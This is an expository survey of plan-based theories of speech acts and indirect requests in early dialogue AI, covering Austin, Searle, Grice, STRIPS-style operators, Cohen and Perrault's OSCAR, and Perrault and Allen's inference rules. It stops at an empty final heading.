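# Plan inference in cooperative dialogue and speech act theory

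## What does it mean to infer the plan behind an utterance?

Plan inference, or plan recognition, means working out a person's goals and intended steps from what they say or do. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers began to build computational theories of how people do this in conversation. They took from philosophy the idea that speaking is a kind of action, and from robotics a way of describing actions that let a program arrange them into plans. On this view, an utterance is a step in the speaker's plan, and understanding it partly means inferring the rest of that plan.

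*A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) describes a customer in a shop who asks "Where are the steaks?" and a clerk who replies "How many do you want?" The reply does not answer the question, yet few customers would find it odd. To produce it, the clerk must have taken the words as a question about a location, then inferred that the customer wanted the location in order to reach the steaks, and wanted to reach them in order to have some. The clerk then makes a decision rather than another inference, adopting the customer's goal and resolving to fetch the steaks personally. The number matters only after this decision, because the clerk cannot fetch the order without it.

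None of these steps is certain. The customer might be a hygiene inspector, for example. The clerk has no direct access to the plan and must infer it from the utterance and general knowledge about shops and shoppers, so the clerk's belief about it may be false.

### Saying as doing

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), started from sentences that are neither true nor false. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. Austin came to think that every utterance is an action, and distinguished three acts within it. The locutionary act is uttering words that belong to a language and follow its grammar. The illocutionary act, which is what most later writers mean by a speech act, is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asking, warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering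 them, such as convincing or frightening someone. So the customer at the steak counter utters an English interrogative, asks where something is, and prompts a clerk to act. The speaker doesn't control that last result, just as someone who offers evidence doesn't control whether the hearer believes it.

Grammar alone often doesn't determine which illocutionary act a speaker is performing. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) give the example "The door." To understand this as a request to open the door, the hearer may have to notice that the door is shut, that the speaker is carrying two armloads of groceries, and that the speaker wants to be on the other side.

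John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), tried to state exactly when someone has performed a given illocutionary act. For a request the conditions are these, in Cohen and Perrault's summary:

| Condition | What a request demands |
|---|---|
| Normal input and output | The hearer is not deaf; the speaker is not mute, joking or acting |
| Propositional content | The words describe a future act by the hearer |
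| Preparatory | The hearer can do the act, the speaker believes this, and it is not obvious to both that the hearer will do it anyway |
| Sincerity | The speaker wants the hearer to do the act |
| Essential | The utterance is an attempt to get the hearer to do it |
| Force | The speaker wants the hearer to realize that this is the attempt |

Most of the table concerns what the two people believe and want, so programmers could hope to use it in their programs. The last row comes from Grice.

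In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked what separates telling people something from merely getting them to think it. Suppose a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will suspect that man. The murderer intends to produce a belief but has not told the detective anything, and the scheme works only if the detective does not recognize the intention. Letting the audience see the intention is still not enough. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he intended. Grice therefore required that the speaker intend to produce an effect in the hearer by means of the hearer's recognizing that very intention. Pointing at the door to get a greedy visitor to leave meets this requirement, but throwing a banknote out of the window does not.

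Grice added that if a speaker gives someone information in the hope that he will act on it, the hoped-for action is not part of what the utterance meant, as long as the action depends only on the information. By this standard, the customer's plan for dinner is not part of the meaning of "Where are the steaks?", so a clerk who infers the plan is inferring more than the question meant.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and placed several maxims under it. Two concern quantity. A speaker should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more informative than that. If a man mending a car needs four screws, his helper should hand him four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim.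 Extra information might only waste time, though it might also confuse a hearer, or mislead one who assumes it has a point. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered this.

Applying either maxim requires knowing the purpose of the exchange. The same reply can be too long for one purpose and too short for another, and speakers often leave the purpose unstated. Grice gave no procedure for finding it, but he described talking as a variety of purposive, rational behavior, and artificial intelligence researchers already had programs for simple forms of such behavior.

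### Plans as chains of operators

The standard model was STRIPS, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program that holds a world model, a set of logical statements about where things are. A goal is a statement the program must make true. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which are a list of statements to delete from the model and a list of statements to add. Statements on neither list stay unchanged, so the programmer does not have to state, for instance, that moving the robot leaves the furniture where it is. The need to specify what an action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem.

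Two operators are enough for an example:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(x, y) | robot at x | robot at x | robot at y |
| push(u, x, y) | robot at x; object u at x | robot at x; u at x | robot at y; u at y |

Let the robot stand at *a* and a box at *c*, and let the goal be to have the box at *b*. The planner looks for an operator that adds "box at *b*" and finds push(box, *c*, *b*). One of its preconditions, the box at *c*, already holds. The other, the robot at *c*, does not, so it becomes a new goal. The operator goto(*a*, *c*) achieves it, and needs only that the robot be at *a*, which is true. The plan is complete: go to *c*, then push the box to *b*. Working from the goal to the operators that achieve it, and from their unmet preconditions to further operators, is backward chaining. (STRIPS itself combined this with search forward from the initial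 state.)

Cohen and Perrault stated several such principles for purposeful agents in general. One is not to plan an action whose effects will hold anyway. This rules out both pushing a box to where it already is and asking for something that is about to happen, so part of Searle's preparatory condition on requests follows from a general principle of planning. Another lets a planner who doesn't know something make finding it out a goal. The last is that everyone expects everyone else to act this way.

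That expectation makes plan inference possible, because it lets an observer follow the chain in the opposite direction. Perrault and Allen turned each rule for building plans into a rule for inferring them. If the hearer believes that someone wants to do an action, it is plausible that this person wants its effects. If someone wants a condition to hold, it is plausible that the person wants to do an action that the condition makes possible. For example, knowing where the steaks are makes it possible to get them, and the effect of getting them is having them. Each step is a conjecture. Being at the meat counter is a precondition of both buying steak and inspecting the refrigeration, so a program also needs a way to rate the candidate plans.

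### Believing that there is a gate, and knowing which

A robot can plan with a model of physical objects such as boxes, but a speaker also needs at least a rough model of other people's minds. The early theories used two logical operators (not planning operators): B(A, P) for "A believes that P" and W(A, P) for "A wants P to be true". P can be any statement, including one about someone's beliefs or wants, so the operators can be nested. For example, B(clerk, W(customer, P)) means "the clerk believes that the customer wants P". Every conclusion of plan inference takes this form.

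The order of the symbols matters, as Perrault, Allen and Cohen (1978), in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, showed with three things that might be true of a passenger, A, at a railway station:

1. A believes that the train leaves from gate 8: B(A, gate = 8).
2. A believes that the train has a gate: B(A, ∃x gate = x).
3. A knows what the gate is: ∃x B(A, gate = x).

The second and third differ only in whether "there is an x" falls inside the belief or outside it. In the second, A believes that some gate or other exists, while in the third there is a particular gate that A believes to be the one. A passenger in the second state cannot board the train and has a reason to ask. With the third form, a passenger can also believe that the clerk knows the gate without knowing it herself, and nobody could sensibly plan a question without this kind of belief.

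Perrault and Allen named three states of knowledge. KNOW(A, P) holds when P is true and A believes it. This is weaker than the philosophical notion of knowledge, which also requires good reasons for the belief. KNOWIF(A, P), knowing whether, holds when A knows that P or knows that not-P. Someone who asks a yes/no question wants to be in this state. KNOWREF(A, D), knowing what a description refers to, holds when exactly one thing fits the description D and A believes of that thing that it is the one that fits. Someone who asks "Which gate?" wants to know what a description refers to in this sense.

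Wants have the same ambiguity. "John wants to take a train" may mean that he wants one particular train or that any train will do. The difference matters to a clerk whose train is full.

The formalism assumes highly idealized agents who believe every logical consequence of their beliefs and never contradict themselves. Cohen and Perrault conceded that the logic should be weaker. The formalism also treats wanting and intending as the same thing, though people want many things they don't intend to pursue.

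There is no obvious limit to how deeply beliefs about other people's beliefs must be nested. Disagreeing with someone requires two levels, my own belief and my belief about theirs. Cohen and Perrault point out that a successful lie requires three, because the speaker must believe P while believing that the hearer believes that the speaker believes not-P. A hearer who suspects the lie needs four.

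Mutual belief is the limit of this series: both parties believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. These further levels can matter in ordinary conversation. Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here" to a host who has left a window open. Both know about the window, but the guest thinks the host has forgotten it. Then the guest cannot count on the remark to work as a request to close the window, and a host who knew what the guest thought would have no reason to hear it as one. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gave a series of counterexamples to show that no finite number of levels is enough to define a speech act, and proposed that speaker and hearer must mutually believe that the recognition has taken place. Cohen represented the infinite list of beliefs in finite storage with a circular data structure, in which a belief space refers back to itself, and three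 levels usually sufficed.

### Being watched and being understood

Plan inference does not require communication. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) imagines an observer who sees someone get a gun and knows of only two plans that include this step, hunting and robbing a bank. The person then goes to a bank. Robbery is now the simplest explanation, but a hunter who needed to cash a check on the way would have done the same. Kautz calls this kind of inference keyhole recognition. In intended recognition, by contrast, the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately acting to make the intention clear.

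Kautz credits both terms to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. Their *Beyond question answering* (1982) argues that people who question a computer expect it to respond to goals they have not stated, so such a system is more like the clerk than a keyhole observer.

A hearer who assumes the speaker is cooperative has extra evidence. A speaker who wants the hearer to reach a conclusion has to choose words that, together with what the two of them share, let the hearer reach it. If an utterance supports several incompatible conclusions equally well, the speaker could not have counted on the hearer to pick the right one. Perrault and Allen turn this into a rule in which the hearer prefers to treat an inference as intended, but falls back on a more literal reading when the possible intended inferences conflict. Someone watching through a keyhole can't use this check, because the person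 being watched did not choose their actions with an audience in mind.

In symbols, the difference is one more layer of nesting. B(S, W(A, P)) means "S believes that A wants P", while B(S, W(A, B(S, W(A, P)))) means "S believes that A wants S to recognize that A wants P". The steak counter example fits both formulas. If the customer meant the clerk to offer service, "Aisle four" would not respond to that intention. If the customer meant to fetch the steaks alone, "How many do you want?" offers help that the customer didn't request. The clerk can ask "How many do you want?" in both cases, but the customer has indirectly made a request only in the first.

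### Where the work began

According to Traum's review, *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, Bertram Bruce at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) was the first to connect speech acts with planning programs. Cohen, Perrault and Allen followed at the University of Toronto, with what Traum considers probably the most influential work on speech acts in the field. Cohen studied how a speaker plans what to say, while Allen studied how a hearer recognizes that plan, using a simulated railway clerk as the test. At SRI, Barbara Grosz was arguing by 1980 that communication requires reasoning about the beliefs, goals and plans of several agents at once. *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* (1981), by David Israel and BBN's Candace Sidner, examines speakers who just state a goal and expect the hearer to act on it.

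The Toronto group limited its study to conversations in which two people cooperate on one task and do not change the subject, and it modelled only requests, statements and questions. It left promises for later because a promise creates an obligation, and the formalism represented only beliefs and wants.

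## How can speaking be planned like any other action?

Before a program can infer the plan behind an utterance, someone has to specify what such a plan looks like. Philip Cohen's program OSCAR, written at Toronto in the late 1970s, plans what to say. Given a goal and a model of its user, it searches for a series of actions, possibly including speech acts, that achieves the goal. Perrault and colleagues set the target that, in any specified situation, OSCAR should plan all the speech acts a person could appropriately perform, and no others.

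Cohen and Perrault published the fuller theory in 1979. They used their intuition to judge what was appropriate and did not test speakers. They also did not address wording, so OSCAR outputs a structure such as REQUEST(OSCAR, user, open the door). The English sentences below are ones a person might use to make such a request.

### Requests and statements as operators

Cohen and Perrault described speech acts with the same kind of operator that a planner uses for moving a box. They sorted the preconditions into two groups. The can-do preconditions state what makes the action possible. To walk out of a room, for instance, an agent must be in it. The want precondition is that the agent wants to do the action. Agents who have put an action into their own plan already want to do it, so this precondition becomes important when the plan includes an action by someone else. A planner who relies on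 another person to open a door has to make sure that person wants to open it, and an obvious way to do that is to speak.

With S for the speaker and H for the hearer, the first version of the two operators was this:

| Operator | Can-do preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| REQUEST(S, H, act) | B(S, H can do act) and B(S, B(H, H can do act)) | B(H, B(S, W(S, act))) |
| INFORM(S, H, P) | B(S, P) | B(H, B(S, P)) |

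So after a request, the hearer believes that the speaker wants the act done, and after a statement, the hearer believes that the speaker believes P. (The inner B(S, …) in the effect of REQUEST is there because the formalism counts as goals only what agents believe they want.)

People usually make requests to get things done and state things so that others will believe them. But a hearer may understand a request and refuse it, and the speaker has still made the request. Cohen and Perrault therefore left the hearer's agreement, a perlocutionary effect in Austin's terms, out of the definition of the illocutionary act.

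A planner still has to get from the act to the agreement, because OSCAR gains nothing from a user who knows that it wants the door open and stays seated. Two mediating acts fill the gap:

| Mediating act | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSE-TO-WANT(S, H, act) | B(H, B(S, W(S, act))) | B(H, W(H, act)) |
| CONVINCE(S, H, P) | B(H, B(S, P)) | B(H, P) |

These are little more than placeholders. On this account, a speaker can convince people of something just by letting them know that he believes it. Cohen and Perrault admitted that this trivializes persuasion, and thought a better CONVINCE would supply reasons, and reasons for those reasons, until it reached beliefs that people can be expected to share. They also noticed the bizarre consequence that a liar who sees that the hearer has accepted the lie could apply CONVINCE in reverse and come to believe it too.

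Searle had suggested that exam questions and real questions were different speech acts. Cohen and Perrault could treat them as the same act because they kept the mediating acts separate. A teacher who asks a pupil for the capital of France wants to know what the pupil thinks and does not intend the pupil to convince anyone, so the teacher's plan stops before CONVINCE.

Some versions of the operators don't leave the hearer this freedom. McEleney (2006), in *Speech act theory*, describes definitions from Bruce, Perrault and Allen in which one effect of a request is that the hearer intends to do the act, and objects that they ignore the hearer's choice. McEleney thinks even the weaker effects are too strong if speakers can be insincere, because a suspicious hearer may not believe that an honest speaker means what she says.

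### "Please open the door"

Perrault and colleagues illustrate the planning with a closed door. OSCAR is outside a room, the user is inside, and OSCAR's goal is to be in the room. ("Believes" and "wants", for a program, mean only that its model contains the corresponding statements.) With the operators above, the plan grows backward from the goal:

1. Moving into the room would achieve the goal, but it requires an open door.
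2. If the user opened the door, that requirement would hold. The want precondition of this action is that the user wants to open the door, and OSCAR does not believe that the user does.
3. CAUSE-TO-WANT would produce the want. It requires the user to believe that OSCAR wants the door opened.
4. REQUEST has exactly this effect, so OSCAR adds a request to the plan.
5. OSCAR checks the can-do preconditions of the request, which are that the user can open the door and believes so. If both hold, the plan is complete.

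The result is "Please open the door." Now suppose opening the door takes a key, and OSCAR believes the user doesn't know where the key is. Step 5 fails because ∃x B(user, location of key = x) is false, so OSCAR makes this statement a new goal. CONVINCE would achieve it, INFORM would make CONVINCE possible, and INFORM requires only that OSCAR believe the key is in the closet. The plan now has two speech acts: "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." OSCAR would leave out the second sentence if the user knew where the key was, and the request if the user already wanted to open the door.

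Some of Searle's conditions on requests follow from this plan, although the operator does not include them. A request concerns a future act by the hearer because the plan lacks such an act at step 2. The sincerity condition, that the speaker wants the act done, is the reason for planning the request. For INFORM, the sincerity condition is that the speaker believes P, which is a precondition of stating P. The reason for stating it is instead that the speaker wants the hearer to believe it. Cohen and Perrault therefore doubted that "sincerity condition" referred to one kind of thing.

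OSCAR could also complete step 4 with "I want you to open the door," an INFORM whose content is a want and which has the same effect as the request. In the first version, however, only the request involved checking that the hearer believed she could do the act. Cohen and Perrault moved that check into CAUSE-TO-WANT, where it applies to both. A speaker who has said "I want you to open the door" can still back out later by claiming only to have mentioned a wish, but it is much harder to back out by claiming only to have made a request. The operators did not explain this difference, so Cohen and Perrault pointed to Allen's work on the plans that a speaker intends the hearer to recognize.

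### Questions as requests for information

If OSCAR had to fetch the key itself and didn't know where it was, it would have a reason to ask. Cohen and Perrault treated a question as a request that the hearer inform the speaker of something. But OSCAR could not plan a question using INFORM as they had defined it, because to put INFORM(user, OSCAR, P) into a plan, it would have to fill in P, which is what it is trying to find out.

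They added two operators that allow a planner to include an answer in a plan without knowing what the answer will be. D is a description, such as "the location of the key", and S is the person who will answer:

| Operator | Can-do precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORMREF(S, H, D) | ∃y B(S, D = y) | ∃y B(H, B(S, D = y)) |
| INFORMIF(S, H, P) | B(S, P) or B(S, ¬P) | B(H, B(S, P)) or B(H, B(S, ¬P)) |

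INFORMREF underlies questions with "what", "when" and "where", and INFORMIF underlies yes/no questions. Each has its own version of CONVINCE. To plan "Where is the key?", OSCAR must believe that the user knows where it is, just as the passenger at the station believes that the clerk knows the gate. Someone on the telephone can likewise assume that the person at the other end knows whether one object in the room is on top of another. Perrault and colleagues had found no earlier account of asking or informing, including Searle's, that allowed for such beliefs about what the other person knows.

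The operators let OSCAR ask a question only if it believes that the hearer knows the answer, whereas people ask strangers who only might know. Cohen and Perrault traced this requirement to their idealized logic of belief. They also left out "why" and "how" questions, whose answers are actions or whole plans.

### Asking through someone else

Cohen and Perrault proposed a way to check whether a list of conditions for a speech act was right, which Searle had not offered. People can request any action, including another speech act, so good definitions should still produce sensible plans when one act is nested inside another. Questions had already revealed a fault in the definition of INFORM, and requests passed through a third party revealed one in the definition of REQUEST.

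Suppose that S wants to learn from Tom where the key is, but can speak only to John. S can say "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is," which comes out as:

REQUEST(S, John, REQUEST(John, Tom, INFORMREF(Tom, S, location of the key)))

One precondition of REQUEST was that the speaker believes the hearer can do the act. John is the speaker of the inner request, so he can make it only if he believes that Tom knows where the key is. S can make the outer request only if S believes that John can make the inner one, so S must already believe that John believes that Tom knows where the key is. Real speakers don't need such a belief, since they can send a message through a receptionist without any idea of what the receptionist thinks Tom knows.

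The fault came from Cohen and Perrault's own guideline that preconditions begin with "the speaker believes". They now ruled that no can-do precondition should begin that way. The precondition of REQUEST became that the hearer can do the act, and the precondition of INFORM became P. The planner checks both against her own beliefs, whoever the speaker will be. A parent can then plan to have a child tell someone that the key is in the closet, even if the child doesn't know it yet. INFORMREF and INFORMIF kept their preconditions, because an intermediary who doesn't know where the key is can't tell anyone.

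CAUSE-TO-WANT still required John to believe that he could do what S asked, and hence that Tom knew where the key was. S need not establish this belief beforehand, because John can get it from the request itself. A hearer who recognizes a request can infer that the speaker thinks its preconditions hold, and may come to believe this too. Cohen and Perrault called this a side effect of the speech act. The belief can pass through any number of intermediaries in this way. An intermediary who passes on the request without accepting the belief can be accused of insincerity.

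A request relayed through someone else may convey information that doesn't help the person who finally receives it. Suppose S asks someone to get Tom to do something that requires the key. The request conveys that S thinks Tom knows where the key is, which doesn't help Tom if he doesn't know. S then has to add something like "Tell Tom that the key is in the closet." OSCAR could plan third-party requests, but it could not easily construct the plans with side effects because its algorithm did not account for how beliefs change between one speech act and the next.

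### Does the theory need speech acts at all?

In *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985), Cohen and Hector Levesque argued that the operators were redundant. They claimed that requesting need not be a basic action in the theory, and that a hearer can respond properly to a request without first classifying it as one. Instead, they used a general theory of rational agents and a rule about what imperative sentences convey.

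Three definitions do much of the work. A persistent goal is one that an agent keeps until she believes that she has achieved it or that she never can. An agent is helpful to another if she adopts as a persistent goal any act that the other wants her to do, unless it conflicts with her own goals. An agent is sincere about P if, whenever he wants someone to believe P, he wants that person to know it, which requires P to be true. Applied to "Open the door," the argument runs as follows:

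1. Both parties know that the hearer is listening. By the rule for imperatives, she takes it as mutually believed that the speaker wants her to think he wants her to commit herself to opening the door.
2. If they also mutually believe that he is sincere about this, the outer layer drops away, and it is mutually believed that he does want her to commit herself.
3. Anyone committed to an act within their competence eventually does it or decides that it is impossible, and opening the door isn't impossible. So it is mutually believed that he wants her eventually to open it.
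4. She is helpful and has no conflicting goal, so she adopts opening the door as a persistent goal.
5. By the same reasoning as in step 3, she eventually opens the door.

The word "request" appears nowhere in the argument. For Cohen and Levesque, it names the part from step 1 to step 3, much as mathematicians name a lemma so they can reuse it without proving it again. "Comply" names the part from step 3 to step 5. Another language might divide the same steps at different points.

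This approach can handle remarks that aren't serious, which OSCAR's operators would get wrong because REQUEST has the same effect whether or not the speaker is serious. If someone says "Go jump in the lake" when both parties know that the lake is freezing, both also know that the speaker doesn't want the hearer to jump in. The assumption of sincerity therefore fails at step 2, and no request follows. The theory does not explain what the speaker did mean. The approach also allows several sentences to add up to one request, since the hearer can combine the goals they express.

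The drawback is that proofs are long, even for simple cases. Cohen and Levesque conceded that recognizing familiar speech acts would probably be a useful shortcut, though unnecessary in principle. Their agents are as idealized as Cohen and Perrault's, and the 1985 paper works through only imperatives. In *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, Cohen and Levesque (1988) reached the same conclusion with a formal account of intention. In *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque argues that even simple task dialogues involve joint intentions.

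Some conditions in the later version of the theory concern what an agent does *not* believe. In *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, Appelt and Konolige pointed out that a program reasoning with these conditions would need an explicit record of what each agent does not know as well as what it knows, and they thought this record would be difficult or even impossible to provide.

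### Believing what people say, by default

Most people who hear that a museum is open believe it without first checking that the speaker is sincere. Raymond Perrault built his later theory around this normal case. In *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse*, he proposed treating an utterance as a change in the joint mental state of speaker and hearer, and describing that change with default rules. A default rule permits a conclusion unless something contradicts it. He developed the idea in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*, which allows for insincere, joking and indirect uses of sentences.

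In Appelt and Konolige's summary, two of the rules are defaults. The first is that someone who says P believes P. The second is that if A believes that B believes P, then A believes P too. Agents can also apply these defaults when reasoning about one another's beliefs. A third rule, which has no exceptions, is that agents still believe after an utterance whatever they believed before it.

Suppose Ann tells Bob that the museum is open. By the first default Bob believes that Ann believes it, and by the second he believes it himself. If he was already sure that it was closed, his old belief persists and blocks the second default, though he still concludes that Ann thinks it is open. If he knows that Ann is lying, his knowledge blocks the first default. If she is lying and he doesn't know it, he believes what he would have believed had she been honest. Ann's own belief that the museum is closed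 also persists, so she doesn't come to believe her own lie, as a liar could under the old CONVINCE.

Unlike Cohen and Levesque's account, these rules don't require anyone to prove that the situation is normal. But Appelt and Konolige found that the rules go wrong when Ann is bluffing and doesn't know whether the museum is open. She expects Bob to believe her, and she has no earlier belief to block the second default, so she adopts his belief that the museum is open. A rule that ignorance persists would prevent this, but then nobody could learn anything from anyone. The rule that beliefs persist also means that Ann can never correct Bob's mistaken beliefs.

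The second default is also hard to compute with. To find out whether Ann believes P, a program would check whether she believes that Bob believes P, then whether she believes that Bob believes that she believes P, and so on without end. Running the rule in the other direction produces many conclusions irrelevant to the problem.

Appelt and Konolige kept the defaults but ranked the evidence in layers, with stronger layers overriding weaker ones. The strongest layer can include the fact that Ann has no opinion about the museum, so her own statement doesn't convince her, but Bob can still believe it. If Bob already believes otherwise, he changes his mind only if the evidence of her utterance ranks above his earlier belief. He also withholds belief if he has evidence that she is lying or only testing a microphone. Appelt and Konolige built the theory into GENESYS, an utterance-planning system.

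The layers do not determine how firmly Bob should hold his belief about the museum. Appelt and Konolige deliberately left that decision to whoever builds the system. They worked out the rules only for statements. Requests would need a similar account of how people take on and give up intentions, for which the two researchers recommended the work of Cohen and Levesque.

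## How does a hearer recognize a request hidden in a question?

OSCAR could plan a request, but it did not choose the words. A hearer has to work out the request from the words alone, and speakers often phrase a request as something else. "Do you have the salt?" has the form of a question, but if everyone at the table can see that the hearer has the salt, the speaker is normally asking her to pass it. This is an indirect speech act, because the speaker makes the request by asking a question.

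Perrault and Allen wanted to explain how a hearer gets from the question to the request using only abilities she needs anyway, such as working out what people are trying to do and helping them do it. Allen's simulated railway clerk used their method on simple English sentences and could handle every example in their 1980 paper.

### Surface acts and rules of inference

Perrault and Allen began by separating the form of an utterance from its purpose. A surface act depends only on the form. "Pass the salt" is a surface request, and "The train is late" is a surface inform. As in OSCAR's plans, a question is a request for information, so "Do you have the salt?" is a surface request that the hearer say whether she has the salt. Surface acts have no preconditions, and they only reveal the speaker's immediate intention. After a surface request, for example, the hearer believes the speaker wants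 her to do the action.

REQUEST and INFORM remained as descriptions of purpose, but each now had a body, which specifies how an agent carries out the act. The body of REQUEST is a state that the speaker has to bring about, in which the hearer believes that the speaker wants her to do the action. A surface request is a standard way of making a request because it brings about this state. Indirect requests are possible because any other utterance with the same result will also do.

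The hearer works from the surface act toward the purpose with reversed planning rules. The clerk at the steak counter used the first two:

| Rule | If the speaker seems to want … | … he may also want … | Planning rule that it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-effect | an action to happen | its effects | To get an effect, plan an action that has it |
| Precondition-action | a condition to hold | an action that requires the condition | To do an action, achieve its preconditions |
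| Body-action | one step of an action | the whole action | To do an action, carry out its steps |
| Know-positive | to know whether P is true | P to be true | To get P, find out whether P is true |
| Want | someone to want to do an action | that person to do it | To get someone to act, get them to want to |

Know-positive has a counterpart, know-negative, because someone who wants to know whether P is true may be hoping that it is false.

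With these rules the hearer can work out what the speaker wants, but not whether he meant her to work it out. Perrault and Allen therefore assumed that people know that others reason by the same rules. A speaker can then count on the hearer to take a particular step, and she can realize that he is counting on it. With A for the speaker and S for the hearer, any simple rule of the form

B(S, W(A, X)) ⇒ B(S, W(A, Y))

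also has a nested form:

B(S, W(A, B(S, W(A, X)))) ⇒ B(S, W(A, B(S, W(A, Y))))

Under the nested form of the action-effect rule, if S believes that A wants her to recognize that he wants an action, she may conclude that he also wants her to recognize that he wants its effects.

Two actions at a dinner table are enough to show the rules at work. To pass an object, a person must have it, and the effect is that someone else has it. To reach an object, a person must be near it, and the effect is that she has it. Suppose S has the salt and both people know this. Her reasoning about "Do you have the salt?" then runs as follows:

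| Line | What S believes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is making a surface request that S say whether she has the salt | (starting point) |
| 2 | A wants S to recognize that he wants her to say whether she has it | Action-effect |
| 3 | A wants S to recognize that he wants to know whether she has it | Action-effect, nested |
| 4 | A wants S to recognize that he wants her to have it | Know-positive, nested |
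| 5 | A wants S to recognize that he wants her to pass it | Precondition-action, nested |
| 6 | A is requesting that S pass the salt | Body-action |

The last step is possible because line 5 describes A trying to bring about the state in the body of REQUEST. "Can you reach the salt?" takes two more steps. Being able to reach the salt makes it possible to reach it, reaching it results in having it, and having it makes it possible to pass it.

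S also has to do some planning to interpret "I want the salt", because A has mentioned only his goal and several actions might achieve it. Perrault and Allen added nested versions of the planning rules for such cases. If passing the salt is the obvious way for S to give A what he wants, she can conclude that he expected her to think of it.

### Two ways to the secret

A hearer may give the same response whether or not the speaker has made a request. Perrault and Allen derived both a literal and an indirect reading of "Do you know the secret?" On the literal reading, the hearer, S, thinks the speaker, A, is asking a yes/no question, and anything more she infers about his goals is her own conjecture. On the indirect reading, she thinks A intends her to conclude that he wants to hear the secret.

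| Line | Literal question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A makes a surface request that S say whether she knows the secret | The same |
| 2 | A wants S to recognize that he wants her to say whether she knows it | The same |
| 3 | **A is asking whether S knows it** | A wants S to recognize that he wants to know whether she knows it |
| 4 | A wants S to want to say whether she knows it | A wants S to recognize that he wants her to know it |
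| 5 | A wants S to say whether she knows it | A wants S to recognize that he wants her to tell it to him |
| 6 | A wants to know whether S knows it | **A is requesting that S tell him the secret** |
| 7 | A wants S to know it | A wants S to want to tell it to him |
| 8 | A wants S to tell it to him | The same |
| 9 | A wants to know the secret | The same |

Both columns end with A wanting to know the secret, and in both cases S may tell him. The difference matters when she can't or won't. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, use the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" A clerk who cannot give the time can answer the literal question plainly, but should respond to an indirect request with a reason as well. A parent leaving a child at the station may mean the question literally, just to make sure that the child knows.

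"Do you know the secret?" can also be an offer to tell it, if both people know that the speaker already knows the secret. Perrault and Allen's program could not find this reading because it could not represent a conditional action ("If you don't know it, I'll tell you").

### Choosing between the readings

The hearer can stop at the literal question or continue to the request, so the theory needs a way to choose. Perrault and Allen used a set of heuristics. They lower the rating of a candidate plan in these cases:

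- It contains an action that the speaker is now performing, and a precondition of that action is false.
- It contains a future action by someone who cannot do it.
- It contains a future action whose effects already hold, or whose effects the speaker does not want.

If several incompatible inferences are possible at some point, they share the rating. S applies these tests to what she thinks A believes, because A can plan only with his own beliefs. At the dinner table, A already knows that S has the salt, so a plan to find this out would achieve nothing. The literal reading therefore gets a low rating, and the request becomes more plausible. The same test explains "May I remind you to take out the garbage?" Once the hearer has understood the question, she has already been reminded, so a literal request for permission is pointless.

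Another heuristic is to prefer intended inferences, which here means favouring the most deeply nested inference unless the nested inferences conflict. This exception explains why "Do you know that the Rapido is late?" can be used to tell someone that the train is late, but "Do you believe that the Rapido is late?" can only be a question.

In the "know" sentence, S can use know-positive to guess that A wants her to know that the train is late, and then infer that he is informing her. She can use know-negative to guess that he wants her *not* to know it. In this logic, "S does not know P" implies that P is true, so A would be trying to keep S from believing that the train is late by getting her to recognize a goal that implies it is late. That plan makes no sense, so only the know-positive guess is left. "Believe" does not imply that the train is late, so neither guess can be ruled out this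 way. The two guesses compete, and S falls back on the literal question.

Expectations can also override the indirect reading. Suppose an employer tells job applicants that she wants to know how many of them can write a certain program, and then asks each one, "Can you write it?" The applicants will take this as a question about their ability, not a request to write the program. Perrault and Allen expected an algorithm to interpret the question correctly if it gave a high rating to acts that fit a strong expectation.

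### Postulates and literal meanings

The main rival account within linguistics came from David Gordon and George Lakoff, who listed four conditions for a sincere request: the speaker wants the action done, the hearer can do it, the hearer is willing to do it, and the hearer would not do it without the request. They proposed that a speaker can make a request indirectly by asserting the condition on the speaker ("I want you to …") or by asking about a condition on the hearer ("Can you …?"). Their "conversational postulates" link each of these forms directly to the request.

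Perrault and Allen objected that the postulates do not cover "Is the salt near you?" and do not explain why "Do I want the salt?" and "Does he want to pass the salt?" fail as requests. On a plan-based account, "Do I want the salt?" fails because a speaker learns nothing by asking others about his own wants. "Does he want to pass the salt?" is a reasonable question, but the answer does not help the speaker get the hearer to pass the salt.

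The postulates also do not cover "John asked me to ask you to leave," which has at least three readings. The speaker may be asking the hearer to leave and giving a reason, reporting something John did, or telling the hearer that John wants her to leave. Perrault and Allen derived all three, but they had to add a rule about what follows from a reported action. They did not know how many such rules English would require.

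Perrault and Allen's theory developed an account that Searle had published in 1975. According to Allen and Hinkelman's summary in *Using Structural Constraints for Speech Act Interpretation*, Searle held that the structure of a sentence determines a literal speech act. If that act is inappropriate in context, the hearer reasons her way to an indirect one, which the speaker has performed if he intended her to reason this way. Perrault and Allen supplied explicit rules for this reasoning. They also made it less essential that the literal act be inappropriate, because their preference for nested inferences can lead to a request even when the literal reading makes sense. For instance, a speaker who says "I want you to pass the salt" may be both stating a want and making a request.

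### Where the exact words matter

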